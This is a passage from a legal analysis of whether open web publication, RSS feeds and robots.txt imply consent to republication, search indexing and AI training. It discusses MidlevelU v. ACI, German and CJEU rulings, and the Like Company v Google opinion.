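In *MidlevelU v. ACI*, unlike in the cache cases and *Meltwater*, the publisher had deliberately sent its articles out for other programs to fetch. Erin Tolbert, a nurse practitioner, founded MidlevelU in 2012 to sell educational programmes and other resources to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and she used a free blog to attract customers. The blog's RSS feed carried the full text of every article, whereas many blogs sent out only headlines or summaries. The website's code also permitted search engines to copy and archive every page. The website and feed had a general copyright notice, but the individual articles did not.

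The defendant was Newstex, a news aggregator that did business as ACI Information Group and mainly sold licensed news to companies. In 2013 it created the Scholarly Blog Index, which it marketed to academic libraries. Newstex had licences for some sources, but for thousands of other blogs it only subscribed to their RSS feeds. Software summarised each article as it arrived, and the Index published the summary with a link to the original. Paying subscribers could also open a tab that showed the blog's own page in full without leaving the Index. The tab used an iFrame, a piece of code that displays one web page inside another.

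In early 2017 Tolbert found extracts from her articles on the Index's website. She bought a subscription, searched for her company's name and found 823 entries. In her view, the automatic summaries represented the articles poorly, and the iFrames kept readers away from her company's website, where they might have bought something. Newstex removed the entries the day MidlevelU demanded it, but some university libraries continued to list them. MidlevelU sued in 2018, and Newstex closed the Index that year because it was unprofitable.

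The damages depended on copyright registration. Tolbert had registered only the 50 most recent articles, and MidlevelU withdrew two of them during the trial. The jury found that Newstex had wilfully infringed 43 of the remaining 48. Under American law, an owner can recover statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, only for works registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. This rule excluded 16 of the 43 articles, and the jury awarded $7,500 for each of the other 27, a total of $202,500.

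The trial judge did not let the jury consider an implied licence. On appeal, Judge Pryor, writing for the Eleventh Circuit, applied a wider test but held that no reasonable jury could have found a licence on the evidence. He compared a website to a shop whose owner permits the public to come in on business. That permission does not cover climbing through a back window or coming in to throw a party.

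Newstex relied first on the website's code, which allowed all crawlers, as Field's robots.txt file had. But Newstex had not used a crawler; its own witness testified that it collected articles through RSS feeds. Pryor compared the crawler's entrance to a front door and the RSS feed to a back window, and reasoned that permission to use one did not imply permission to use the other.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Newstex, because MidlevelU had set up its feed for programs to collect the articles, while a back window is not meant for visitors. A crawler could also have copied the same text from the website. Still, the analogy shows that the operator of one kind of program may learn very little from a signal addressed to another kind.

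Pryor's second comparison concerned what Newstex did with the articles once it had them. Entering by the front door now meant reading them in a feed reader for personal purposes, and throwing the party meant selling computer-written summaries with the full pages attached. This comparison is more convincing because it depends on the use that the publisher had invited. The only trial evidence about how people use feeds concerned personal reading, and Tolbert said she had set up her feed to make the blog easier for her readers to access.

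Newstex could still have won by proving that publishers generally understand an unrestricted feed as permission to republish. But it offered no evidence that any other website republished articles from feeds, that publishers customarily accepted the practice, or that MidlevelU knew of it and allowed it. The feed carried whole articles, but that did not make up for the missing evidence.

Newstex was partly responsible for the gap in its evidence. Its chief technology officer, Christopher Moyer, had sworn before the trial that websites with RSS feeds are widely understood to welcome redistribution. The trial judge barred him from telling the jury this because Newstex had not disclosed him as an expert witness in time. The appeal ruling therefore establishes only that Newstex failed to prove such a custom among publishers, not that none exists. A better-prepared defendant might bring independent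 witnesses and examples of publishers who accepted republication. It might also need to show that the particular publisher knew of the practice.

Pryor declined to decide whether *Field* was correct, since Newstex would have lost either way. This appeals court has therefore never firmly supported the licence for cached pages. Pryor cited Jasiewicz's article, which proposes applying *Field* beyond search engines, only for its acknowledgement that some courts had hesitated to do so. The appeals court's ruling binds federal trial courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The other three decisions came from trial courts and bind no other judge.

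### Free to read and free to republish

Newstex also claimed fair use, arguing that the articles had no commercial value to MidlevelU because anyone could read them for free. Pryor replied that the issue was whether Newstex's use was commercial. A publisher that does not charge its readers may still want to charge a company that republishes its work. The blog also had commercial value to MidlevelU as a way of attracting customers.

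Newstex paid other publishers for full-text licences, which was evidence of a market for such permission, though the sums could be small. Eric Goldman, a law professor who followed the case, disclosed in his blog post *A Blog's RSS Feed May Not Grant an Implied Copyright License* that Newstex paid him about $2 a month to syndicate the blog.

Free publication had helped the defendant in *Field*. Jones reasoned that Field gave his works away, had never earned anything from them, and could point to no market in which search engines paid to display cached pages. Jones also found no sign that readers used cached links in place of Field's website. Newstex's copying was different because it sold access to complete articles in an industry where it already paid some suppliers.

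The jury had rejected the fair use defence, and Pryor had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could have done so. He did not rule that republishing a blog in this way can never be fair use. The jury could have found that the iFrames made a visit to MidlevelU's website unnecessary, although MidlevelU had no evidence of lost readers. *More Confirmation That RSS Feeds Aren't Just "Really Simple Stealing"*, also on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the discussion of harm unsatisfying, because the Index had so few customers that it could hardly have replaced the original.

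A more recent appeal makes the role of the iFrames less certain. Higginson (2026), in *Emmerich Newspapers, Inc. v. Particle Media, Inc.*, considered a local news publisher's claim against NewsBreak, an aggregator that links to other companies' stories. Stanford's *Emmerich Nwspr v. Particle Media* (2026) explains that NewsBreak framed the publisher's web pages inside its app and, because of a technical fault, sometimes reproduced the full text under its own web address. The Fifth Circuit held that embedding the articles did not directly infringe the publisher's right to display them, according to Haynes Boone's *Fifth Circuit Rejects "Server Test" and Adopts "Transmit Requirement"* (2026). The court based its decision on who transmitted the work to the reader and whether that transmission was permitted.

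An aggregator that only frames a live page may therefore not need a licence for the display, at least in the Fifth Circuit. This would not have settled the dispute over Newstex, because Newstex had also received the articles through the feed and used software to summarise them. The trial judge had also seen some evidence that Newstex hosted the articles itself.

### The argument that feeds invite republication

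The Electronic Frontier Foundation had urged the Eleventh Circuit to find a licence. RSS stands for "really simple syndication", and the group argued that syndication means republishing. It said MidlevelU had put whole articles into a format designed for that purpose, then complained when someone used it as intended. It compared this to posting an essay on a public page and suing visitors whose browsers store a copy.

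In its brief, the group also argued more broadly that, over decades of use, people come to share expectations about what they may do with material they receive through a technical standard such as RSS. If courts ignore those expectations, it said, a publisher can offer its work through a common protocol and later sue people for using it in the ordinary way, which the group called a legal "gotcha".

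The dispute was over whether the ordinary use of a feed includes selling articles as well as reading them. Newstex had failed to prove that it does, and the brief asserted it without proof. The word "syndication" in the format's name is weak evidence, because newspapers have long syndicated columns and comic strips by selling the right to print them. The browser comparison supports a licence for readers, which McLaughlin had already recognised, but not one for a company that resells the articles. The group also said that MidlevelU had posted no warning against republishing its feed. MidlevelU had not expressly prohibited republication, but both the feed and the website carried a copyright notice.

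The worry about damages has more force. The judge had told the jury that it could not award money for the unregistered articles but could consider how Newstex had treated them when setting the award for the registered ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation calculated that MidlevelU had in effect received about $250 for each of 823 articles, most of which it had never registered. Pryor upheld the instruction because the unregistered articles bore on whether Newstex had acted wilfully, and the award of $7,500 per work was well below the legal maximum of $150,000. A company that wrongly assumes it has an implied licence can therefore owe large sums even if the publisher doesn't prove it lost money.

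Observers disagreed about how much the decision had settled. Plagiarism Today's *11th Circuit* (2021) described it as probably the last word on a dispute that had divided aggregators and authors for more than 15 years, but said it came after spammers had largely stopped scraping feeds. The post on Eric Goldman's blog read the decision as a warning to aggregators, but not as definitively resolving the scope of the licence. It noted that everyone knows services such as Feedly collect feeds and show the full text to their users. An Israeli court had also found, in 2013, that an implied licence excused republication from a feed. The Goldman blog's reading is safer, because Pryor's decision depended so heavily on Newstex's failure to present evidence.

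### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Signal | Publisher's knowledge | Use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Field v. Google* (2006) | robots.txt open to all crawlers; no "noarchive" tag | Admitted knowing about cached links and how to prevent them | Free cached pages in search results | Implied licence |
| *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008) | No robots.txt block and no removal request | Inferred from his complaint | Free cached pages in search results | Implied licence; use after the lawsuit left undecided |
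| *AP v. Meltwater* (2013) | No robots.txt block on licensees' websites, many of which had terms against commercial use | Almost no contact with Meltwater before the lawsuit | Extracts in paid reports | No licence; not fair use |
| *MidlevelU v. ACI* (2021) | Full-text RSS feed; website open to all crawlers; general copyright notice | No evidence that it knew of a practice of republishing feeds | Summaries and framed articles in a paid index | No licence; jury's rejection of fair use upheld |

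Field and MidlevelU both told crawlers that they could copy everything. Their cases differ most clearly in what each publisher knew about the copying that followed. Field knew that Google would display a stored copy, knew how to prevent it and chose not to. There was no evidence that MidlevelU had foreseen or accepted a paid index of its articles.

The copiers also differed in how they treated refusals. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft ran a familiar service and honoured objections made in advance. Newstex removed MidlevelU's articles promptly when asked, but it had already been selling access to them for about two years. It also had not shown that there was a recognised signal a blog could use to offer its feed to readers while refusing republication. Meltwater would not commit to obeying robots.txt.

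Payment may also have mattered, since both losing companies sold access to the material. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the search engines were businesses too, and the four cases differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive. The evidence differed as well. The copier has to prove an implied licence, and Field and Parker supplied much of that proof themselves by admitting that they knew how to opt out. If a publisher makes no such admission, the company has to prove both the custom and the publisher's knowledge of it, which Newstex could not do.

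## Implied consent in European copyright law

Four years after *Field v. Google*, German judges reached much the same result but declined to call it a licence. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU copyright law binds courts in every member state, has since accepted that consent can be implicit, but under conditions that few web publishers would meet just by staying silent. In November 2026 one of the Court's advisers considered the newest version of the argument, that news publishers who leave their articles open to crawlers implicitly agree to let chatbots use them.

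### The German thumbnail rulings

The German dispute began when Google's image search displayed thumbnails of pictures that an artist had published on her own website. She had not blocked crawlers, and had added keywords to the site's code that helped search engines find it. When she sued, an appeal court in Jena found that the thumbnails infringed her copyright, but dismissed her claim as an abuse of her rights because she had attracted the crawlers herself.

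Germany's Federal Court of Justice also ruled for Google, in *Vorschaubilder I* (2010), but for a different reason. German law distinguishes between granting a right to use a work and merely consenting to an act that would otherwise be unlawful. An owner who grants a right has to show unambiguously that she means to do so, and the judges did not think that putting pictures online showed this. Mere consent depends on how her conduct looks to an outsider, even if she intends no legal consequence. Someone who puts pictures on the open web without using the available technical blocks has to expect the uses that are customary there. These included thumbnails in image search, so Google could take the artist to have consented.

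Because bare consent gives the user no right, the owner can withdraw it for the future. But the artist could not withdraw hers just by telling Google that she objected. The judges held that such an objection contradicted her conduct as long as the pictures stayed online without a block. A search engine processes enormous numbers of images automatically, so they thought it unreasonable to make it check for individual objections when she could easily block it. On this point the German rule is harder on rightholders than the American one, under which a lawsuit ordinarily ends an implied licence that nobody paid for.

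The Federal Court widened the idea in *Vorschaubilder II* (2011). A photographer had licensed some websites to show his picture of a television presenter, but the disputed thumbnails came from other sites, which had no licence. The court ruled against him, holding that his agreement to an open posting on the licensed sites covered thumbnails of every copy the search engine found, since its software could not distinguish authorised copies from unauthorised ones. It is hard to call this the photographer's own choice, because he could have insisted that his licensees block image search but had no control over the settings of websites that had taken the picture without asking.

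*Vorschaubilder III* (2017) concerned photographs that customers of a password-protected website had copied onto the open web. The owner had never published them openly, so consent could not be inferred from open publication. The Federal Court still found no infringement. By then the CJEU had ruled that linking to an unlawful copy can infringe if the linker knows, or ought to know, that it is unlawful, and that those who link for profit are presumed to know. The Federal Court declined to apply that presumption to search engines because the internet depends on them. It therefore protected image search without finding consent, which is arguably a more candid explanation of the 2011 result as well.

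### Links, reposts and frames

The CJEU addressed open publication in *Svensson* (2014), a case about the author's right to control communication to the public. The company Retriever Sverige had given its customers links to articles that Swedish journalists wrote for a newspaper's free website. The Court held that a link to a protected work infringes only if it brings the work to a "new public", meaning people whom the rightholder did not have in mind when authorising the original publication. Anyone with an internet connection could already read the articles, so the links did not reach a new public. The Court would have treated a link that let readers past a subscription barrier as reaching a new public.

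Two years after *Svensson*, the Court redescribed the ruling as one based on consent, although the judges had not said in *Svensson* that the journalists had consented to the links. Authors who had expressly and unreservedly agreed to publication on a newspaper's website, without technical measures to restrict access from other sites, could be regarded as having authorised communication to internet users in general. On that account, the permission came from the authors' actual agreement to publication, and the lack of access restrictions determined only how wide an audience it covered.

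Under *Renckhoff* (2018), that permission does not extend to reposting a copy on another website. Dirk Renckhoff, a photographer, had licensed a travel website to publish his picture of the Spanish city of Córdoba. A pupil at a German secondary school found it there, with no restriction on downloading, and used it in a presentation that the school then posted on its own website. One of the Court's advisers proposed treating this as lawful because the picture was freely available, the pupil had named the source and nobody was making money. The judges disagreed, reasoning that a link stops working if the photographer has the original taken down, but a copy on another server remains. If posting a picture once allowed everyone to repost it, the photographer could no longer end its use. The judges also considered it irrelevant that Renckhoff had not restricted what visitors to the travel site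 could do with the picture.

The Court requires more of rightholders who object to framing. The German Digital Library displays thumbnails of works in museums and archives. VG Bild-Kunst, a German society that manages artists' rights, would grant the library's foundation a licence only if the foundation took technical measures to stop other websites from framing the thumbnails. In *VG Bild-Kunst* (2021), the CJEU held that a rightholder may impose such a condition, and that a website that frames a work by circumventing the measures communicates it to a new public. But the Court also held that a rightholder who wants to limit consent to framing must use effective technical measures. Otherwise, it reasoned, users would struggle to find out whether the rightholder objected, particularly if the work had several owners or licensees.

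A publisher who writes "no framing" at the foot of a page has therefore not effectively refused framing. This reasoning should not be extended to copying. In *Renckhoff*, the photographer won without having used a technical measure or given a written warning, because the school had made its own copy, as a crawler also does.

### Notice before consent

The Court's main ruling on silence concerned printed books. A 2012 French law allowed digital editions of books published in France before 2001 and no longer on sale. The national library listed these books in a public database, and if their authors and publishers did not object within six months, a collecting society could license digital editions. Two authors, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the decree that put the law into effect.

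In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the CJEU agreed with the French government that the EU's 2001 copyright directive requires an author's consent before a use but allows that consent to be implicit. But it added that courts have to define the circumstances for implicit consent strictly, or the requirement of prior consent would mean little. Every author must actually be told that a third party is going to use the work and how to forbid it. Without that information an author can't take a position on the use, and the supposed consent is "purely hypothetical". The French law did not guarantee that each author would hear about the database, so a failure to object within six months did not prove consent. The cultural value of bringing old books back did not excuse the lack of consent either, because the EU's legislators had provided no exception for it.

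This comes close to Simmons's conditions for treating the board members' silence as consent. It is also stricter than the German test, because the CJEU asked what the authors had been told, while the Federal Court had asked what Google could infer from the artist's website.

A later case shows that the information need not come in a letter. The heirs of Kenny Clarke, a jazz drummer, objected when France's national audiovisual archive sold recordings of his performances online. French law allowed the archive to presume that performers had authorised such uses. In *Spedidam* (2019), the CJEU accepted the presumption, provided that a performer could rebut it. A musician who takes part in a recording made for broadcast knows what it is for and performs for that purpose, so implicit consent can be inferred from taking part rather than from silence.

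Together these rulings suggest a fairly clear rule. Someone who knowingly publishes on an open website accepts that others will direct readers there, and has to use technical means to prevent it. For a use that involves a new copy or a new publication, failure to object counts as consent only if the rightholder actually knew about the use in advance and had a workable way to stop it. The first German thumbnail ruling might pass this test, because the artist had tried to attract search engines and could have blocked them. The second is harder to defend, because it treated a photographer as having consented to the use of copies he had never authorised.

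The rule is hard to follow on a large scale. The German judges put the burden on publishers because a search engine cannot deal with each of them individually, and neither can anyone else who crawls billions of pages. A strict reading of *Soulier and Doke* would make implicit consent nearly useless to such companies. The Court may have intended this, since France also had many authors to reach and the Court said that any exemption from asking them has to come from legislation.

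### *Like Company v Google*

A Hungarian publisher's lawsuit has brought implicit consent before the CJEU again, this time over a chatbot's use of web pages for grounding. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the publisher, Like Company, runs several free, ad-funded news sites, including balatonkornyeke.hu. It accuses Google of infringing its rights between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024 through the chatbot now called Gemini, which was called Bard at the start of that period.

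Like Company relies on a right that the EU created for press publishers in 2019, not on copyright in the articles. This right lets publishers control the copying and making available of their publications by online services. It does not cover links, single words or very short extracts.

The company's example is an article of 21 July 2023 about Kozsó, a Hungarian singer who hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user named the website and asked Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini's answer described a 25-metre pool and reported critics' fears for the animals, neither of which was in the article.

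The regional court for the Budapest area paused the case and put four questions to the CJEU, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026, before the Court ruled, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published an independent proposal for how to decide the case. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) summarises press publishers' complaint that companies extract articles from their websites without authorisation or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles and so reduce the publishers' income. The concern about replacement explains why a publisher might welcome a search engine but object to a chatbot, since a search result gives people a reason to visit the website and a good summary can make the visit unnecessary.

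Google mainly argued that it needed no permission. Its lawyers said at the hearing on 10 March 2026 that Gemini neither stores nor reproduces protected articles, according to *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* (Preiss, 2026). Google also argued that a publisher who leaves its articles open has implicitly consented to their use.

Szpunar rejected that argument in a separate part of the opinion. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, sets out the reasoning at point 227. The programs that scrape websites for chatbots are not fundamentally different from those that index them for search, and Google uses the same programs for both. A publisher's attempt to block them, through robots.txt or otherwise, therefore "may affect the display of the website concerned in search engines". Szpunar treats this as a reason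 not to infer consent to grounding from a website being open.

The inference is sound, though limited. If a publisher may lose its place in search results by refusing the chatbot, it has an obvious reason other than agreement for not refusing. Judge Cote had reasoned similarly about robots.txt in *Meltwater*. Blake Field's situation was quite different, since the tag he left out would have removed only Google's cached link.

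The European Publishers Council, a trade body, had described the same problem to regulators in a submission published by the British government. It argued that blocking Google's crawler would be self-defeating because it would damage a publisher's listing in Google's search results and send its readers to other websites, without putting any pressure on Google.

### How far the reasoning reaches

Szpunar's argument at point 227 depends on how Google arranges its crawlers, so it could weaken if Google changed the arrangement. Google has offered a partial separation since September 2023, two months after the dolphin article appeared. Publishers can name Google-Extended in robots.txt to refuse some AI uses of their pages, and Google has said that this does not affect their place in search. Google's documentation later listed grounding in the Gemini app among those uses. The Capitol Forum's *EU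 Deepens Google AI Search Probe with New Questions on Media Opt-Out* (2026) reports a newer control for the AI answers in Google's search engine. In August 2026 the European Commission was asking publishers whether they would use it. Google says that this control also does not affect ordinary search rankings.

If these controls work as Google describes, a publisher that ignores them can less easily cite the fear of losing search traffic as its reason. The same is true when a chatbot company's crawler has no connection with a search engine, since a publisher can block that crawler and still appear in search results. But an easy way to refuse is only one of the conditions in *Soulier and Doke*. The publisher must also have been informed of the use, and a new name in a crawler's documentation does not inform the people who run a small Hungarian website unless they read it.

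Rejecting implicit consent also helps publishers less than it might seem to, because a chatbot needs their consent only for uses that their right covers, and Szpunar interprets that right narrowly. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), its press release on the opinion, the right protects an article's form of expression, not the facts it reports. A chatbot's use of an article can infringe either when the chatbot accesses the article unlawfully, for instance by circumventing a paywall or another effective barrier to scraping, or when its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

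Open publication therefore still has some legal effect under Szpunar's approach, even though it is not consent. A publisher with no paywall and no block cannot claim that the chatbot bypassed access restrictions, so it has to show that the answers closely follow its articles. Like Company would probably fail to show this on its present evidence, since, as Rijo notes, Szpunar thought that the dolphin summary did not appear to meet the test, and Google could therefore win the case even if it loses the argument about consent.

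The opinion largely does not apply this analysis to training. Szpunar considered the two questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training, so on his view a developer would not need to argue that publishers had consented.

Schrepel, who studies competition law, criticises the evidence behind the opinion. He counts 34 points where Szpunar makes a claim about the market for news and AI, 18 of them without a source. None cites a competition authority, although five such authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. Schrepel does not dispute that blocking Google's crawler can hurt a publisher's search listing, but he objects that Szpunar uses this fact to reject implicit consent and then, eight points later, says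 publishers are in a strong bargaining position. The two passages are hard to reconcile, because if publishers cannot safely refuse, Szpunar is right about consent but too optimistic about bargaining.

Before the opinion appeared, the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, warned that a rash ruling in the case could push Europe towards an economy of licences, in which non-European multinationals sell AI as a service while the problem of creators' consent stays unsolved. Like Company's claim illustrates this problem because it relies on a right that belongs to the publisher. Even if the court rules that publishers must be asked, the journalists who wrote the articles may not have been.

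The CJEU had not ruled by early December 2026. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating after he delivered it. Once they answer the questions, the Hungarian court will have to apply the answers to Like Company's evidence.

### Publishing and reusing as separate acts

Sixteen days later, on 19 November, Szpunar gave his opinion in *Streamz and Others*, another case about openly published news. The CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) describes the opinion. A Belgian law of 2022 set up a procedure for press publishers and online services to negotiate over the use of articles. Companies including subsidiaries of Google and Meta asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul parts of the law, and that court referred questions to the CJEU.

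In Szpunar's view, the press publishers' right does not apply when a publisher makes its own articles available on an online service. But if the service then reuses those articles, it performs an "autonomous act" that falls within the publisher's exclusive right and so needs authorisation. This rules out one argument for implied consent, that publishing an article ends the publisher's control over its use. The Court rejected much the same argument about photographs in *Renckhoff*.

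A publisher could still, in principle, implicitly consent to the second act by its conduct, as the Court allowed in *Soulier and Doke*. But the copier would need evidence that the publisher agreed to the reuse itself, and the original posting would not provide it. Szpunar also insisted that a publisher must remain free to refuse the use of its articles or to allow it without charge. Belgium may supervise negotiations and require online services to disclose the information needed to work out a price, but both sides must be free to decline a contract. The case, like *Like Company*, is still awaiting judgment.

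## Whether consent to reading or indexing covers AI training

A publisher who lets people read a page and lets search engines list it has agreed to some copying. Several writers have argued that this openness also permits training, or soon will. Their argument is stronger for pages that publishers maintain today than for the pages in early training sets. It also depends on what each publisher knew, which a developer can rarely prove.

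### Unused opt-outs

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, made an early and very broad version of the claim. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024, CNBC's Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him whether AI companies had effectively stolen the world's intellectual property. According to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman replied that under the web's "social contract" since the 1990s, anyone could copy and reproduce what was openly online. "That has been freeware, if you like," he said. He made an exception for websites that had explicitly opted out.

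Suleyman combined two different defences by appealing to a social contract, which is a claim about consent, and calling the copying "fair use", which needs no consent. His comparison with freeware doesn't help him much either, because freeware comes with an express licence in which the owner announces that people may use the software for free. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman describes content on the open web* (2024) took the word to cover modifying a work as well as using it, while Search Engine Land's definition mentions only downloading, installing and using it. Most web publishers had not announced that people could freely use or modify their work.

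Pomerantz draws two conditions for implied consent from *Field v. Google* and the cases that followed it. Industry practice must make it clear to owners that doing nothing may count as permission, and the particular owner must have known how to refuse and chosen not to. Both conditions could eventually be met for AI training. Publishers can now name AI crawlers in robots.txt, add an ai.txt file stating whether developers may use their work for commercial training, or put "noai" and "noimageai" tags in their pages. OpenAI, Adobe, Amazon and Google also run their own opt-outs. Pomerantz accepts that the United States has no universal opt-out standard yet. If one emerges, she argues, a court may treat a publisher who knowingly doesn't use it the way Blake Field was treated, since he knew how to suppress Google's cached link and left it in place.

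The strongest argument for finding consent is that an owner had an easy and familiar way to refuse and chose not to use it, because this doesn't depend on web content having always been free to take. Developers would also find this defence simpler than fair use, which requires a court to weigh several factors, including the effect on the owner's market. Pomerantz expects that developers would then sign fewer licensing deals, and that small publishers without technical staff would struggle most to opt out. But she presents the argument as a prediction about what courts may come to accept.

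### The "freedom to learn"

Perault (2026), writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, reaches a similar practical result by a different argument. *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* argues that people may read, analyse and build on anything they can lawfully access, and that they should keep this freedom when they use a machine. On this view, a publisher chooses whether to post a work openly, put it behind a paywall or keep it offline. After that, it can sue over AI output that infringes its copyright, but it cannot forbid training.

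Perault compares publishers who object to training with earlier ones who tried to control their readers. In 2001 the consulting firm KPMG demanded that websites sign an agreement before linking to its site, and internet users responded by linking to it indiscriminately. In the early twentieth century a publisher printed a notice in a book forbidding anyone to resell it for less than a dollar, and lost in the Supreme Court. But linking to a page or reselling a book doesn't make a new copy of the work. Training involves making several copies, and copyright reserves copying to the owner. The examples therefore show that a publisher cannot use a notice to gain a right it never had, but not that it gives up an existing right by publishing openly.

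Search engines are a closer comparison, since they copy whole pages without asking. Perault points out that search engines could never have negotiated with every publisher, and that they sent publishers readers in return. AI developers couldn't negotiate with every publisher either, but it is unclear whether they send publishers readers.

Andreessen Horowitz has a financial stake in the answer. Perault argues that licensing would burden startups, which he calls "Little Tech", more than their large rivals. That may well be true, and lawmakers could consider it, but a startup's costs are not evidence of what a publisher agreed to.

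Perault therefore argues mostly that developers need no permission. To argue for consent, he would have to show that publishers took open posting to include permission for training, and he would then be relying on the premises of the implied licence argument.

### Authors who could not refuse, or did not know how

An implied licence requires the copier to act on the owner's apparent permission, so that permission must be apparent when the copying happens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on Common Crawl archives from 2016 to 2019. It did not publish instructions for blocking its own training crawler, GPTBot, until August 2023, and Google introduced its own opt-out, Google-Extended, the following month. A publisher's failure to use either opt-out in 2018 is therefore not evidence that it permitted training.

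Developers can reply that publishers could already block Common Crawl's crawler, or every crawler. But Common Crawl described its archive as a resource for researchers, and a publisher that blocked all crawlers would have dropped out of search results. Developers can also say that anyone who objects can use the new signals now, but that reply helps only with new copies. A company that copied a page in 2018 did not rely on the publisher's silence in 2026. Nor does a company that makes a fresh copy from an old archive today, unless it first checks the site's current signals. Pomerantz is concerned with future training, so the objection narrows her argument without defeating it.

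Her second condition, actual awareness, is harder to meet, because an author can know that AI companies train on web pages without knowing which line in which file will stop them. Developers can cite years of press coverage of the lawsuits, but that is mainly evidence that authors know about the training. Field admitted knowing both about the use and how to stop it. A developer would have to prove the same for each author, which it might manage in a dispute with one newspaper but not for a dataset of billions of pages. Knowledge would be easiest to prove for publishers such as large news companies with lawyers and web teams, which are also the best placed to have opted out already.

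### What publishers get in return

Pomerantz concedes that search engines generally display pages in a way that benefits the pages' owners, while training puts the work to an entirely different use that may compete with them. She thinks this could make courts hesitate. The difference also affects whether a publisher's silence implies consent. Failure to object looks like acceptance when a search engine brings the publisher readers, but a publisher that may lose readers to a use may have stayed silent because it didn't know about it or saw no point in objecting.

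Perault replies that inclusion in training data helps people discover a publisher, and that many publishers want to be included. He describes a shift from "search engine optimization" to "AI optimization". Some publishers surely want this. A hotel or a software company gains if chatbots describe its products accurately, even if nobody visits its website. Newspapers and novelists are in a different position because they sell the text itself.

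Perault gives no figures for how many readers publishers gain through training, and he acknowledges that some publishers report losing traffic to AI. He also discusses training together with fetching pages at a user's request, although links back to the source usually come from fetching. Where a publisher does benefit, that suggests it would have agreed if a developer had asked, but this hypothetical consent is not a licence.

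### A custom that only the copiers follow

Publishers' silence can count as consent only under a custom they share. A developer therefore cannot announce a way to refuse and then treat everyone who missed the announcement as having agreed. One counterargument is that web customs, such as robots.txt, have often started with a few technical people and spread. The Internet Engineering Task Force now has a working group on signals for AI preferences, whose participants include Creative Commons, the nonprofit that publishes open licences. If publishers help write the standard and then use it widely, developers will have much better evidence of a shared custom than their own help pages provide.

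Perault supports such a standard but wants it to remain voluntary, so that developers can choose whether to respect a publisher's preference. He gives the example of a library that crawls a government website despite its restrictions. This flexibility would undermine an implied licence, as it did for Meltwater, because a developer cannot rely on the absence of a refusal if it ignores the refusals it finds.

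He also argues that platforms should not opt their users out by default, because the choice belongs to the users. If so, a platform also cannot consent for them by leaving its robots.txt file open.

Some websites now expressly allow AI training. Cloudflare's Content Signals, for instance, let an owner write "ai-train=yes" in robots.txt. Developers can cite these websites as evidence that some publishers accept training, but express permission on some sites makes silence on others harder to interpret as permission. If an owner can say yes or no and does neither, her silence most naturally means that she has not answered. Under Cloudflare's standard wording, an owner who omits the signal for a use likewise neither grants nor restricts permission for that use through the signal.

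### Three websites

The table applies the five premises to three publishers. The first, a blogger, wrote and hosted her own posts and left her site open so that search engines would list it. The second, a magazine, blocks GPTBot but no other AI crawler.

| Premise | Blogger who stopped posting in 2009 | Magazine that blocks one AI crawler in 2026 | Site that says training is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
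| The rightholder acted | Yes | Yes, for articles it owns | Yes, for works it owns |
| The act has a settled meaning | For reading and search | Disputed for training | The site states the meaning |
| The rightholder knew this | Not about training | It knew how to block at least one AI crawler | Yes |
| The use is one of those permitted | No | Uncertain | Yes, for training |
| The rightholder did not say otherwise | She said nothing | It refused one company | It agreed |
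| Result | No licence to train | Possibly a licence for some other companies | Express licence |

A developer's best argument against the blogger is that she has left her site online ever since and could block AI crawlers at any time. Similar reasoning defeated the artist in the first German thumbnail case, but that artist was running her site and had tried to attract search engines. A developer can infer little about an owner's present wishes from an abandoned blog. The owner may have forgotten it, or died and left the copyright to heirs who do not know it exists. The result might change if the developer could prove that the blogger had read about AI crawlers and deliberately left them unblocked when she updated her robots.txt file.

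The magazine is the hardest of the three to classify because its robots.txt file could support either side. The magazine evidently knows that AI crawlers exist and how to block one, so the operator of another crawler can argue that the magazine chose to allow the others. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site’s Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?*, a law firm's advice to businesses, warns that a silent or overly permissive file can become an "unintended welcome mat". But it also describes robots.txt as potentially powerful evidence that a publisher gave no implied licence to crawl or train.

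The magazine may have blocked only GPTBot for other reasons. The editors may not have heard of the other crawlers, GPTBot may have overloaded their server, or the company behind an unblocked crawler may already be paying for access. A court would want to know when the magazine last edited the file, which crawlers the editors knew about by then, and whether the site's terms forbid training. The magazine came close to deciding to admit nine crawlers if it reviewed ten and blocked one, but not if it just added a line after reading a news story about OpenAI. Even a deliberate decision to admit a crawler covers only its visits, because basic robots.txt rules do not address what happens to the copies. The developer would still have to show that the magazine knew this crawler collected training data and understood that leaving it unblocked would signal permission to train.

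OpenAI could find the magazine's articles in Common Crawl's archive, since the magazine has not blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, but that would not give OpenAI an implied licence. The magazine refused OpenAI's training crawler by name. Even if Common Crawl has permission to copy the articles, it normally cannot pass that permission on without the magazine's express agreement.

A site that says training is allowed gives express consent, but that consent has limits. It covers only works whose rights the site controls, so a forum cannot license its members' posts unless its terms give it that right. If the site says only that training is allowed, it is unclear whether a chatbot may fetch the pages to ground its answers, or whether a developer may share its dataset with others. Unless the site promised otherwise, it can usually withdraw permission for future copying.

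### What courts have decided

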